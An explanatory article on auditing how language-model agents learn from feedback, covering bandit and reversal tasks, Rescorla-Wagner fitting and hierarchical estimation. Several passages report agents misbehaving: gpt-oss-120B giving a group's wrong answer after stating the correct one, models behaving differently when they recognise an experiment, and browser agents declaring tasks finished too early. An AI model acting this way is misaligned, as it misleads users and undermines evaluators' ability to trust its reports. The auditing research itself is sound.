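# Fitting cognitive models to audit how language-model agents learn from feedback

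## Learning dispositions and the models used to measure them

A language-model agent is a language model that acts repeatedly and sees the results of its actions, together with the prompt, memory and tools around it. Suppose an agent that schedules meetings for a company has two calendar tools that can both do the job. It has settled on the first, but that tool starts returning errors. The operator would like to know in advance how many failures it will take before the agent switches. An audit examines an agent to support a claim about how it will behave in use, and psychology offers a fairly simple way to audit for this. The auditor has the agent play a game of repeated choice, fits a small learning model to its choices, and works out the answer from the fitted parameters.

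The answer differs between agents. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) used a setup very close to the calendar scenario. It gave four agents three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools and silently changed which group worked during sessions of 90 turns. The tool descriptions stayed the same, so an agent could notice the change only from failed calls. The agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to commit early to one group and stay with it, whether or not the group still worked. The GPT-5.5 agent usually kept calling the working group but called broken ones alongside it. When a group that had never worked before became the reliable one, the GPT-5.5 agent completed 87% of its turns and the DeepSeek agent 66%. The operator's question has no clear answer for the GPT-5.5 agent, because it spreads its calls across groups and never fully switches.

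Some agents rarely switch strategy after an error. Across 6,617 errors in *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, models successfully changed strategy in only 15.3% of cases. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash often reissued a failed call with identical arguments, and when it planned one step at a time, it repeated calls in 30–45% of task instances on two question-answering benchmarks. The model doesn't always cause the repetition. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) covers several agent frameworks, including Google's, which has a plug-in that retries a failed tool up to three times. An operator who counts three failures before a switch may therefore be counting a setting in the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools.

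### Disposition, capability and training

A learning disposition is a stable tendency in how an agent changes its choices after feedback. It differs from capability, which is how well the agent can do the task. Two agents can do equally well but react to failure quite differently.

Two models can earn similar scores while responding differently to failure. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had language models choose between two planets 100 times in a row, where one planet held gold on 75% of visits and the other on 25%. Over 200 runs at the least random text-generation setting, Gemini-2.5 found gold 74.2 times on average and GPT-4.1 found it 73.2 times, a gap within the margin of error. But after a visit that found no gold, Gemini-2.5 switched planets about 1% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 10%. That difference would matter to an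 operator whose usual tool has just broken, because persistence helped in this task but wouldn't help there.

The learning at issue is in-context learning, a change in behaviour caused by what is in the prompt. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, but in-context learning leaves them unchanged. If the calendar agent behaves differently than it did an hour ago, the cause is the three error messages added to its prompt since then.

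A learning disposition belongs to the whole agent, including the harness, which decides what goes into the prompt. In *mini-psych-agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash through 25 psychological tasks with five different memory designs. They kept the weights fixed and emptied the memory before each run (one complete pass through a task), so an agent could learn during a run only from its context. On the 17 tasks with a definable best answer, memory raised the share of optimal choices by an average of 7.5 percentage points. It also made agents more repetitive than people. In one two-stage game, GPT-5.6 Luna with its full history in view repeated its first choice 95.8% of the time, compared with about half the time for a network trained on human choices. An auditor who has measured an agent with one memory design should probably measure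 it again if the operator installs another.

### The bandit task

Researchers usually measure a learning disposition with a bandit task, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options and must learn their average rewards by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. Researchers have long used these tasks with animals and people. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) formalises a setting in which a subject picks one option on each trial, and the researcher then looks for the learning model that best describes that subject's choices.

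The version for language models is plain text. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, gave Claude v1.3 a prompt that described 24 visits to each of four casinos, each with two slot machines that paid either half a dollar or nothing. After every choice, they added the outcome to a list in the prompt, which was all the model had to learn from, and asked for the next choice.

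A bandit task is harder than it looks because the player's own choices determine what it finds out. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, contrast it with gambles whose odds the experimenter states. In a bandit task, the player has only noisy samples from the payouts, and if it always takes the option that looks best so far, it may never discover that another is better. A record of choices therefore carries information about both how the player reacts to good and bad outcomes and how willing it is to try something else.

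The calendar problem maps reasonably well onto a two-armed bandit. The usual tool is a machine with a good record, the second tool is the other machine, and an error is a visit that pays nothing. The bandit leaves out everything an error message contains except that the tool didn't work.

### The learning model

The standard model for such choices is the Rescorla-Wagner model, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 to explain conditioning. It keeps one number, V, for each option: the reward expected from it. After each outcome r, the expectation for the chosen option changes by this rule:

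V ← V + α(r − V)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the prediction error that is added to the expectation.

Suppose a successful call scores 1, a failed call scores 0, and the agent expects 0.9 from its usual tool. If the call fails, the prediction error is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. With a learning rate α of 0.3, the expectation changes by 0.3 × −0.9 = −0.27 and falls to 0.63. If the next call succeeds, the prediction error is 1 − 0.63 = 0.37, and the expectation rises by 0.3 × 0.37 = 0.111 to 0.741. An α of 0 would keep the expectation at 0.9 throughout, while an α of 1 would set it to the latest outcome after each call.

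Keeping α constant means assuming that the learner gives older outcomes less weight, which a learner might not do. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) compares the Rescorla-Wagner rule with an equivalent Bayesian learner, one that updates its beliefs by the laws of probability. The Bayesian learner's learning rate is 1/(t+1) on trial t, so it shrinks as evidence accumulates. This learner weighs its whole history equally, so after ten straight successes it needs roughly ten failures to bring its estimate down to one half, and after a thousand successes it needs roughly a thousand. A Rescorla-Wagner learner with α at 0.3 needs two failures in either case. An auditor has to find out from an agent's choices which learner it resembles.

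The basic rule also treats good and bad surprises alike. A common extension gives them separate rates:

V ← V + α+(r − V) if r is above V, and V ← V + α−(r − V) if r is below V

If the two rates are equal, the model reduces to the original one. If α+ is larger, the agent learns more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones, as Schubert and colleagues found for Claude v1.3. The agent's optimism bias is α+ minus α−. Only α− applies during a run of failures, so it matters most to the operator.

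Expectations still have to become choices. For that the model uses the softmax rule, which for two options A and B gives the probability of choosing A as

P(A) = exp(β·V(A)) / (exp(β·V(A)) + exp(β·V(B)))

The agent's choice depends only on the gap between the two values, and the inverse temperature β sets how strongly. At β = 0 the agent picks at random. As β grows, it picks the higher-valued option more reliably, until even a tiny gap determines the choice. Wang and colleagues write τ for the same quantity, while one model printed in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) divides the values by a temperature, so a higher number means noisier choice. The size of β also depends on the units of reward. If a study pays in half-dollars instead of dollars and records the payout in dollars, β has to double to describe the same behaviour.

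Inverse temperature is easy to confuse with sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness when a language model generates text. Inverse temperature is an estimate of how closely the choices follow the learned values. Schubert and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero and still had an inverse temperature to fit.

With both rules in hand, the operator's question has a numerical answer. Say the agent expects 0.9 from its usual tool and 0.5 from the alternative. The basic model updates only the option the agent chose, so the alternative stays at 0.5 while each failure multiplies the value of the usual tool by (1 − α−). After n failures in a row it stands at 0.9 × (1 − α−)ⁿ. Switching becomes more likely than staying once this drops below 0.5, which takes more than ln(0.5/0.9) / ln(1 − α−) failures. With α− at 0.3 that means two failures, with 0.1 it means six, and with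 0.05 it means twelve. The inverse temperature doesn't move the crossing point, but it changes how sharp the switch is, as these calculated chances of choosing the usual tool again make plain:

| Failures in a row | α− = 0.3, β = 5 | α− = 0.3, β = 20 | α− = 0.1, β = 5 | α− = 0.1, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | over 99% | 88% | over 99% |
| 1 | 66% | 93% | 82% | over 99% |
| 2 | 43% | 24% | 76% | 99% |
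| 3 | 28% | 2% | 69% | 96% |
| 6 | 12% | under 1% | 47% | 39% |

An agent with α− = 0.1 and β = 20 would seem unresponsive to the first three failures, sticking with the same tool, and then become more likely to switch over the next few. An agent with the same α− but β = 5 would occasionally try the other tool from the start, and might well succeed by chance.

Some agents become more likely to repeat a choice after it fails, whereas everything above assumes that failure makes a choice less attractive. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small language models choosing among four candidate actions had a 0.06 probability of issuing a particular wrong call before they had tried it, and a 0.54 probability once the prompt contained the failed attempt. No value of α− between 0 and 1 can produce this increase, because a failure can only lower V or leave it unchanged. A model of these agents would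 also need a perseveration term for the tendency to repeat the previous choice whatever its outcome.

### From psychiatry to language models

Psychologists and psychiatrists had been fitting models like this to people for years before anyone tried it on a language model. They call the resulting set of numbers a computational phenotype. In biology, a phenotype is a measurable trait of an organism. Montague, Dolan and colleagues (2012), in *Computational psychiatry*, extended the word to traits defined in terms of a computational model. They noted that nobody had yet measured such traits in people on a large scale, so the idea's usefulness was untested.

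Fitted models appeal to psychiatrists because one symptom can have several causes. A patient with apathy may get little out of rewards or may find effort unusually burdensome, and Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* that a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know which. Questionnaires don't separate the two well, but a fitted model might. The same reasoning applies to the agent that keeps calling a broken tool. Failures may barely change its expectations, or it may repeat whatever it did last, and these two problems would presumably need different remedies.

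Patzelt, Hartley and Gershman (2018), in *Computational Phenotyping*, use the Rescorla-Wagner learning rate as their standard example of a phenotype, and make the stronger claim that such parameters can yield quantitative predictions about a person's future behaviour. Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, tested how stable these phenotypes are by having 90 people do seven tasks, including a two-armed bandit, every week for 12 weeks. The stability of the parameters ranged from 0.49 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect stability, and some of the variation over time followed practice and mood. Even in people, then, each parameter has to be tested separately to establish whether it measures a stable tendency.

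Work on language models began with Binz and Schulz, who tested GPT-3 on a set of classic experiments in 2022 and published the results in a journal the following year. GPT-3 beat human subjects in their bandit task but showed no sign of directed exploration, which is trying an option because little is known about it. Its score alone would not have revealed this. Researchers soon began fitting learning models to language models' choices. Schubert and colleagues fitted both versions of the Rescorla-Wagner model to Claude v1.3. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) adopted the word "phenotype" for a comparison of 35 language models. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) reported 1,200 bandit experiments on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral. A simple learning rule described the choices well once it allowed the value of a reward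 to depend on the other option's reward.

Some critics think it is misguided to apply cognitive models to language models, because a language model's architecture has little in common with a brain. Wang and colleagues answer that a theory can predict behaviour correctly before anyone understands the underlying mechanism. That seems right, since we need to assume only that the calendar agent chooses roughly as if the number 0.63 were stored inside it. But the case for using cognitive models then depends on whether their predictions are correct.

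### Describing and forecasting

An auditor who reports fitted parameter values makes two claims. The first is that the model, with approximately those values of α− and β, describes the agent's choices in the bandit task. The second is that the values predict the agent's behavior elsewhere, such as in the company's calendar system.

The descriptive claim can fail on its own. Fitting software returns the best available α even when the model is wrong for the agent, and the value of α doesn't show that the model is wrong. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) fitted models to agents playing a game against an opponent. Under ordinary prompting, a reinforcement-learning model was the best candidate for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1, but it still generally failed to reproduce how they had played. For Gemini, no learning model fit better than a reference player that mixed its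 moves in fixed proportions and learned nothing, so a learning rate fitted to that agent would not have described anything real. Evidence for or against the descriptive claim comes from the task itself, for instance from whether simulated players with the fitted parameters behave like the real one.

Such evidence cannot settle the forecasting claim, and the human research gives reason for caution. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (2022) compared parameters from the same young people across several learning tasks. Most parameters carried over poorly from one task to another. Those for exploration and noise in choice carried over better, but for two of the three pairs of tasks they still fell short of what perfect carry-over would give. The differences between these learning tasks are smaller than the difference between slot machines and calendar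 software with written error messages.

Jaffré and colleagues test the questions separately. With simulated participants, their procedure recovered average sensitivities to effort, punishment and reward that correlated at about 0.9 with the true values. With 72 real volunteers, the correlation between estimated sensitivity to effort and questionnaire scores for fatigue had a magnitude of only about 0.47. Both results are respectable, but even perfect recovery in simulation would not guarantee any correlation with fatigue scores.

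A model that misdescribes how agents choose might also still rank them correctly by how soon they abandon a broken tool. An operator might be content with that, provided nobody then explained the ranking by the agents' "learning rates". If a fit gives the calendar agent an α− of 0.1, and the calculation from that value predicts six failures before it abandons the tool, an operator can check the forecast by breaking the calendar tool in a test environment and counting the failures over many runs and with several agents.

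## Choosing a task and running the agent

An auditor who wants to estimate α− for the calendar agent needs a task in which agents with different values of α− make different choices. Many simple games don't meet this requirement. If one machine pays every time, an agent that finds it and keeps choosing it never sees another bad outcome, so its later choices don't show how it reacts to one.

### Matching the task to the worry

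The usual task for studying optimism bias is instrumental learning, in which the player works through several two-armed bandits in mixed order. Coda-Forno and colleagues included a version in CogBench. It uses the same story that Schubert and colleagues gave Claude v1.3, with 96 visits to four casinos that have two machines each. Each machine pays a dollar on either 75% or 25% of visits, so the agent continues to see both wins and losses whichever machine it prefers. In two casinos one machine is better, and in the other two both pay equally often.

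The casinos with equal machines help separate α+ from α−. Suppose both machines pay 25% of the time and the agent starts out expecting 0.5 from each. A learner with equal rates lowers its estimate of the machine it is playing towards 0.25, so the other machine soon looks better and the learner switches. With α+ at 0.3 and α− at 0.1, the rare wins raise the estimate about as much as the frequent losses lower it. The estimate stays around 0.5, so this optimistic learner has little reason to switch. An agent that just repeats its last choice would also stay, and the auditor has to distinguish the two when fitting.

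An instrumental learning task is less useful to the operator worried about broken tools, because a good machine stays good throughout. In a reversal task, the best option changes without warning once the player has had time to learn it. One dataset in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* comes from 386 people who chose among three options for 90 trials. The best option gave a reward 80% of the time and the others 20%, and the best option changed every 15 trials.

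The task would be much less informative if the best option gave a reward every time. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) used such a reversal task, in which a single missing reward shows that the options have switched. The 32 human players typically made one error after each switch and recovered at once. A fixed rule, "stay after a win, shift after a loss", described their choices best, whereas three macaques adjusted over several trials. Capable language models would presumably play like the people, so fitting would give them all the same extreme learning rate. This is a problem for the calendar case, because a tool that is down usually fails on every call. An auditor can estimate α− from intermittent failures, but using that estimate to forecast behavior in a complete outage assumes that the agent learns the same way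 in both.

The agent also shouldn't be able to predict when the better option will change. In another CogBench task, the prompt states that the better machine changes every 18 to 22 trials, so a model could switch machines by counting trials, regardless of recent outcomes. Cao and colleagues have a reversal task in which the player's recent choices can trigger the change, which makes counting less useful.

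Card-sorting tasks test whether a player gives up a rule that has stopped working. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player matches cards by colour, shape or number and learns only whether each match was right. After a run of correct answers, the rule changes without notice. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) changed the rule after five correct matches in a row and computed two error rates. The first is how often a model returns to a rule that feedback since the last change has already ruled out, and the second is how often it errs after three correct answers in a row, when it seemed to have found the rule. An operator would want to know whether an agent tends to go back to broken tools or drift away from working ones, since these are different problems.

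Card sorting gives error rates but no learning rate, and the text version may now be too easy to distinguish the best models well. All the models in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) were much less accurate than humans, and their perseverative errors didn't decline as they saw more of the new rule. About a year later, Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best of them matched or beat 11 human volunteers on the text version.

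An auditor studying exploration has to find out whether an agent tries its second tool to collect information, which is called directed exploration, or just because its choices are noisy. The horizon task separates these explanations by varying how many choices remain. In each game, the experimenter picks the first four plays on two machines, and the player then makes either one choice or six. What the player learns from a choice is useful only if more choices follow, so an agent that picks the less familiar machine more often in the six-choice games than in the one-choice games is showing directed exploration.

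The experimenter forces the first four plays because players who choose freely see more of the machine they like, which makes it hard to tell whether a machine's unfamiliarity or the player's dislike of it affects a choice. In some games, the player sees three plays of one machine and one of the other. In the rest, it sees two of each, so the machines are equally familiar, and picking the lower-paying one more often in long games than in short ones counts as random exploration. The comparison uses only the first free choice, because after that the player's own choices determine what it has seen.

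### The first broad battery

In 2024, Coda-Forno and colleagues combined these ideas in CogBench, the first broad battery of psychology experiments for language models. Its seven tasks provide ten behavioural measures, including learning rate, optimism bias, both kinds of exploration, planning, patience, risk-taking and how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The researchers tested 35 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and many variants of LLaMA-2, all at a sampling temperature of zero. Those models are long out of date, so an auditor today would use CogBench more for its task designs than for its profiles of those models.

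Its main lesson is that a model can score well without exploring much, as Binz and Schulz had already found with GPT-3. Of the seven models shown in detail, all but Google's text-bison outscored people on the horizon task, yet most of them explored little. A player can often earn well in such short games by picking whichever machine has paid more so far.

The other striking case comes from the balloon task, in which each pump adds a point but may burst the balloon and wipe out the points from that balloon. LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version earned the same score with opposite risk-taking. Models in this task tended either to take no risks or to risk everything, and both are poor strategies. The contrast may also be partly an artefact of the published prompt, which asks for a 1 to stop and a 0 to inflate. If the digits kept those meanings throughout, a model that habitually answered 1 would look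 extremely cautious, and one that habitually answered 0 would look reckless.

### Writing the prompt

Coda-Forno and colleagues guarded against such habits by labelling the casino machines with random letters. The order of the options also needs to be randomised, since a preference for the first option looks like learning if the better machine always comes first. Labels should stay the same within a run so that the agent can link past outcomes to the options. Ye also swapped the roles of the tool groups between runs, and the differences in behaviour followed how well each group had worked, regardless of its name.

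Wording can change the result a lot. Ye normally used neutral descriptions, but in one experiment described the same tools either as rival providers or as complementary parts of one service. On a cloud-storage task, GPT-5.5 called all five tool groups per turn under the complementary description and about one under the rival description. Another experiment added advice to reuse the tool that last worked and to switch groups after a failure. Staying with the working group after every change was scored from 0 to 1. With the advice, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86, while that of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 rose only from 0.13 to 0.15.

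If an auditor puts advice in the prompt, the test partly measures how well the agent follows advice. CogBench's prompt for the task with changing machines reminds the model that it has to explore both machines, so it would be a poor prompt for measuring exploration. But if the operator's own system prompt contains such advice, the test should include it. A prompt's wording can also affect fitted learning rates.

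The prompt also determines what the agent can remember. Cao and colleagues compared five memory designs: no history, the full history, the last six records, the six records most similar to the current situation, and summaries of past events with the current event left in full. On a task about learning risks from experience, the full history led to a higher rate of optimal choices than the last six records in all 15 paired comparisons, by an average of 10.9 percentage points. Showing only the last six records would probably distort a fit too. The agent can't give any weight to older outcomes, so a Rescorla-Wagner fit may produce a high learning rate even if the agent weighs everything it sees equally.

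The same problem affects comparisons with people, who normally have to remember what happened. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave volunteers the full history of a card-sorting game, their average score rose from 0.782 to 0.838.

Some answers won't name a legal option. Replacing them with random picks adds noise, which lowers the fitted inverse temperature. Cao and colleagues check each answer against the legal moves and end the run at the first invalid one. This works well when invalid answers are rare, but if an agent tends to produce them after losses, the auditor misses the runs that show how it responds to failure.

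An invalid answer can also be a result. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked a model to divide points between groups of people. The analysis software at first counted the model's refusals as formatting errors because they contained curly apostrophes. Refusals made up 23.8% of answers in one condition and were the main finding. It's safer to keep the text of every invalid answer and report how many there were in each condition.

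### Testing the agent as deployed

The calendar agent will reason, consult its memory and call tools, so the test should include all three. The standard CogBench procedure allowed only one token (roughly a word or part of one) per answer. The casino prompt ended with the word "Machine", and the model's next token was its choice.

One-token answers take little compute, and some models also return the probability of each option. Cao and colleagues recovered these probabilities for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash. When a model reasons before answering, many chains of reasoning can lead to the same choice, and the probability of the final token after one chain isn't the overall probability of that choice. The auditor then has to estimate the overall probability from repeated samples.

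But reasoning can change the behaviour under study. Coda-Forno and colleagues let five models reason before answering and measured how much they used knowledge of a task's structure rather than repeating rewarded choices. This measure rose by 65% when the models reasoned step by step and by 119% when they first considered general principles. Reasoning can affect exploration too. Cao and colleagues switched extended reasoning off, so even their November 2026 results may not hold for the same models with it on.

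Of these studies, Ye's comes closest to a deployed tool-using agent. The models ran in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, with its default system prompt, and the tools were simulated so that mistaken calls could do no harm. At turn 40, each run split into three copies. The working tool group changed back to an earlier group in the first copy, changed to a new group in the second, and stayed the same in the third.

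The unchanged copy shows how much of an agent's behaviour is a reaction to failure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 86% of its calls to the working group when nothing changed, and 53% after a change back to the earlier group. GPT-5.5 made 52% of its calls to the working group in both cases. Without the unchanged copy, an auditor might have thought GPT-5.5 scattered its calls because the tools broke, but it scattered them as much when nothing changed.

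An agent in use also faces the consequences of its own choices. Researchers often replay a person's recorded history instead and ask the model what it would choose next. Replay gives every model the same evidence, which is useful for comparisons. In MindGym, a task suite built by Cao and colleagues, the agent plays live. They compared live play with replay in 160 matched pairs of runs. The replayed histories came from a network trained on human choices, and the agents would have chosen differently on 43–53% of decisions, depending on the memory design. The best memory design also differed between replay and live play in four of eight combinations of task and model.

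Replay can hide a failure to adapt. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) examined Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on human choices. On a reversal task, even a simple model that repeats earlier choices could predict the next recorded choice reasonably well. When Centaur generated its own choices, it shifted only weakly away from the machine that had stopped paying, and in some runs it didn't shift at all. The calendar agent's operator is worried about this kind of failure, so the auditor should have the agent play live.

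Some researchers give the agent the same web page that a human volunteer would see. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou et al., 2026) ran four inexpensive models through ten browser experiments, with ten sessions for each model and task. Only 167 of the 400 sessions passed every completion check. Of the 233 that failed, 191 ended because the agent declared the task finished too early. A script that pressed random keys completed every session it started.

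These sessions measure skill with a browser as well as learning. Removing the screenshots lowered scores by 31–53% on four tasks, including two whose content was available as text. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got further through the tasks than the other four did on average, but Fernandez and colleagues ran it only once per task. The extra difficulty is relevant for an agent that will work in a browser, but for a calendar agent that calls its tools directly, it would mostly add errors unrelated to feedback. CogArena's bandit also always leaves the agent the same number of choices to make, so it can't test how that number affects exploration, as the horizon task does.

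### Agents that recognise the experiment

Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of most of these tasks, along with the results that psychologists expect. An agent that recognises a reversal task might expect the switch and abandon an option after one failure, but it might never do that with a calendar tool.

Bose tested how much recognizing an experiment affects a model's behavior, using five classic experiments and mostly OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the material was either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure. In the conformity experiment, several scripted participants give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. With the textbook material, gpt-oss-120B agreed with the group 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment and never when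 it didn't. In transcripts, the model stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer instead.

Llama 3.3 70B hardly conformed even when the prompt named the experiment. With an added instruction to be agreeable, it conformed 46% of the time on the textbook version but only 4% on the invented one. This gap suggests that it was recalling a famous study, though the comparison is imperfect because the Llama models made more mistakes on the invented task when they answered alone.

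Describing the same outcomes as gains or losses changed gpt-oss-120B's choices only when the prompt named the experiment, but the effect was larger with invented material, so the model wasn't just repeating the published result. Money already spent on a failing project had no apparent effect on choices in any condition. Naming an experiment may also work as an instruction, since a model told that it is in a conformity study could take this as a request to conform. Bose hasn't yet tested this by giving an experiment the wrong name.

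None of the five was a bandit task, so these results don't show how much recognition distorts a learning rate. The risk is plausible enough to justify some simple precautions. The prompt shouldn't name the task, and it should probably avoid casinos and slot machines, which appear in several published prompts. New random outcomes for each run prevent an agent from memorising answers but leave the task easy to recognise, so the auditor should also change the cover story and the payoffs. Changing them one at a time shows which one affected the estimate. The auditor should use several cover stories, because each brings its own associations.

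A good cover story is easy to find for the calendar agent. The auditor can give the agent two calendar tools with made-up names, one of which fails on 20% of calls for a while and then, without warning, on 80%.

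## Fitting the model to the choices

After the agent has played, the auditor uses the record of its choices and outcomes to find the values of α+, α− and β that best account for the choices. For any proposed values, the learning model gives the probability of each choice the agent made, based on what had happened up to that point. The auditor scores the values by the product of these probabilities, which is called the likelihood.

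Such products get very small. If each of 96 choices has a probability of one half, the product is about 10⁻²⁹, and for 50 runs together it is about 10⁻¹⁴⁴⁵, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log-likelihood = ln P(choice 1) + ln P(choice 2) + … + ln P(choice N)

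Every term is zero or negative, so a total closer to zero means a better fit.

### Four choices, worked through

Suppose the calendar agent chooses between tools A and B. Both start at a value of 0.5, and β is 4. The agent calls A three times and then calls B. A works the first time and fails the next two times. The result of the call to B doesn't matter, because no choice follows it.

The two options start with equal values, so the first choice has a probability of 0.5. With α+ = 0.6 and α− = 0.2, the success raises A's value to 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. For two options, the softmax rule reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the value of the chosen option minus the value of the other. The second choice of A therefore has a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−4 × 0.3)) = 0.769. The failure then lowers A's value to 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the probability of choosing A a third time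 falls to 0.636. Another failure lowers A's value to 0.512, still slightly above B's, so the switch to B has a probability of 0.488. The table compares these numbers with those for the swapped rates, α+ = 0.2 and α− = 0.6.

| Choice and result | Value of A before the choice (0.6, 0.2) | Probability | Log | Value of A before the choice (0.2, 0.6) | Probability | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
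| A, works | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
| A, fails | 0.800 | 0.769 | −0.263 | 0.600 | 0.599 | −0.513 |
| A, fails | 0.640 | 0.636 | −0.452 | 0.240 | 0.261 | −1.343 |
| B | 0.512 | 0.488 | −0.717 | 0.096 | 0.834 | −0.181 |
| Total | | | −2.13 | | | −2.73 |

The optimistic learner fits slightly better. Its rates make this sequence 1.8 times as probable as the swapped rates do, and the whole advantage comes from the agent's calls to A after the first success and the first failure. If the agent had switched to B one call earlier, the swapped rates would have fitted better by a factor of about 1.6. Four choices are therefore too few to distinguish the two learners.

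### Finding the best values

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of parameter values with the highest likelihood. With two parameters, an auditor could try every combination on a fine grid. With more parameters, a search program starts from one set of values and adjusts them until the fit stops improving. Such a search can stop at a local peak and miss a higher one. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* proves that the fitting problem isn't convex, so local peaks can't be ruled out. The usual remedy is to start the search from several random points and keep the best result. Wilson and Collins suggest plotting the best likelihood against the number of starting points to see when adding more stops helping.

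In the four-choice example, with β still at 4, the maximum is at α+ = 1 and α− of about 0.41. This is the largest value α+ can take, and the only evidence for it is a single success.

The auditor can limit such leaps by using a prior, a probability distribution describing which parameter values are plausible before any choices are seen. The auditor adds the logarithm of the prior to the log-likelihood and maximises the sum, which gives the maximum a posteriori estimate. Schubert and colleagues fitted Claude v1.3 this way, using a prior for each learning rate that was nearly flat between 0 and 1 but dropped to zero at both ends. In the four-choice example, that prior would lower α+ from 1 to about 0.86 and leave α− near 0.4. The prior affects the estimate less as data accumulate, because each new choice adds a term to the log-likelihood while the prior is added only once.

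Some assumptions keep affecting the estimates even as data accumulate. Wang and colleagues capped the inverse temperature at 5, and nearly all their group estimates ended up at the cap, which is a warning sign in any fit. Starting values matter too. Schubert and colleagues set each machine's initial value to the average reward, while Wang and colleagues set each planet's to zero. With an initial value of zero, an unrewarded visit before the first reward produces no prediction error, so the model learns nothing from it.

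### One run, all runs, or a group of runs

An auditor with 50 runs can fit each run separately, as Schubert and colleagues did. This gives 50 estimates of α−, whose average and spread are easy to report. But each estimate rests on only 96 choices, only some of which follow a loss. *Getting blood from a stone* (2026), a paper on linking behaviour to brain data, explains that many sets of parameters can fit when there are few choices, so two runs with identical true values may give very different estimates.

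The auditor can instead pool the runs, fitting one set of parameters to all 4,800 choices while still resetting the values at the start of each run. This makes the estimates much less noisy but hides any real differences between runs. *Revealing Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making With the hBayesDM Package* (2017), which introduces a fitting package, makes the same point about human data. If an agent gives up quickly in half its runs and hardly ever in the other half, the pooled α− does not describe its behavior in either half.

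Hierarchical Bayesian fitting is a compromise between fitting each run separately and fitting one set of parameters to all runs. Each run has its own parameters, but the model assumes they come from a common distribution, and it estimates that distribution's mean and spread too. The software draws thousands of plausible sets of values rather than returning a single best one, so every parameter comes with a range. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this method on people and on six language models, including GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

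The method pulls noisy estimates towards the group mean, which statisticians call shrinkage. In the simplest case, a run's estimate becomes

w × (the run's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (the group mean), with w = σ² / (σ² + s²)

where σ is the spread between runs and s is the error of the run's own estimate. Say the group mean of α− is 0.2 and σ is 0.05. A run whose own estimate is 0.5, with an error of 0.15, gets a w of 0.1 and ends up at 0.23. If the error were only 0.05, w would be 0.5 and the run would end up at 0.35.

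Human data suggest that this works well. In *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* (2022), a study of a reversal task, the most reliable parameters came from models that partly pooled data across people and sessions. However, the method assumes that the runs form a single bell-shaped group, which the auditor should check by also plotting the estimates fitted separately to each run. If the runs form two clusters, shrinkage pulls the estimates for both towards a middle where there are no runs.

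Shrinkage can also mislead an auditor who compares two agents. Sumiya and Katahira (2020), in *Altered learning under uncertainty in unmedicated mood and anxiety disorders*, comment on a study that gave anxious and healthy participants separate group priors. Fitting two agents this way pulls each agent's runs towards that agent's own mean, so the runs look more separated than the choices justify. An ordinary significance test on the shrunken estimates would then overstate the evidence. It's better to compare the two group means directly, using the ranges that the hierarchical fit gives for them.

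### What differs between runs of one agent

In a study of people, the spread between subjects reflects differences between people. Wang and colleagues call their 200 runs per condition "simulated participants", but every run in a condition used the same weights and instructions. The runs are closer to one person playing 200 times with no memory of earlier runs.

The runs still differ because the machines pay out at random, the order of the options may vary, and the model's own answers vary at any sampling temperature above zero. When both planets held gold on 25% of visits, DeepSeek at one setting split its choices evenly on average, but the standard deviation between runs was 45 percentage points, so most runs must have stayed almost entirely with one planet. Runs with the same parameters could differ this much. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to slow learning combined with nearly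 deterministic choice, which lets a lucky find near the start decide the rest of the run.

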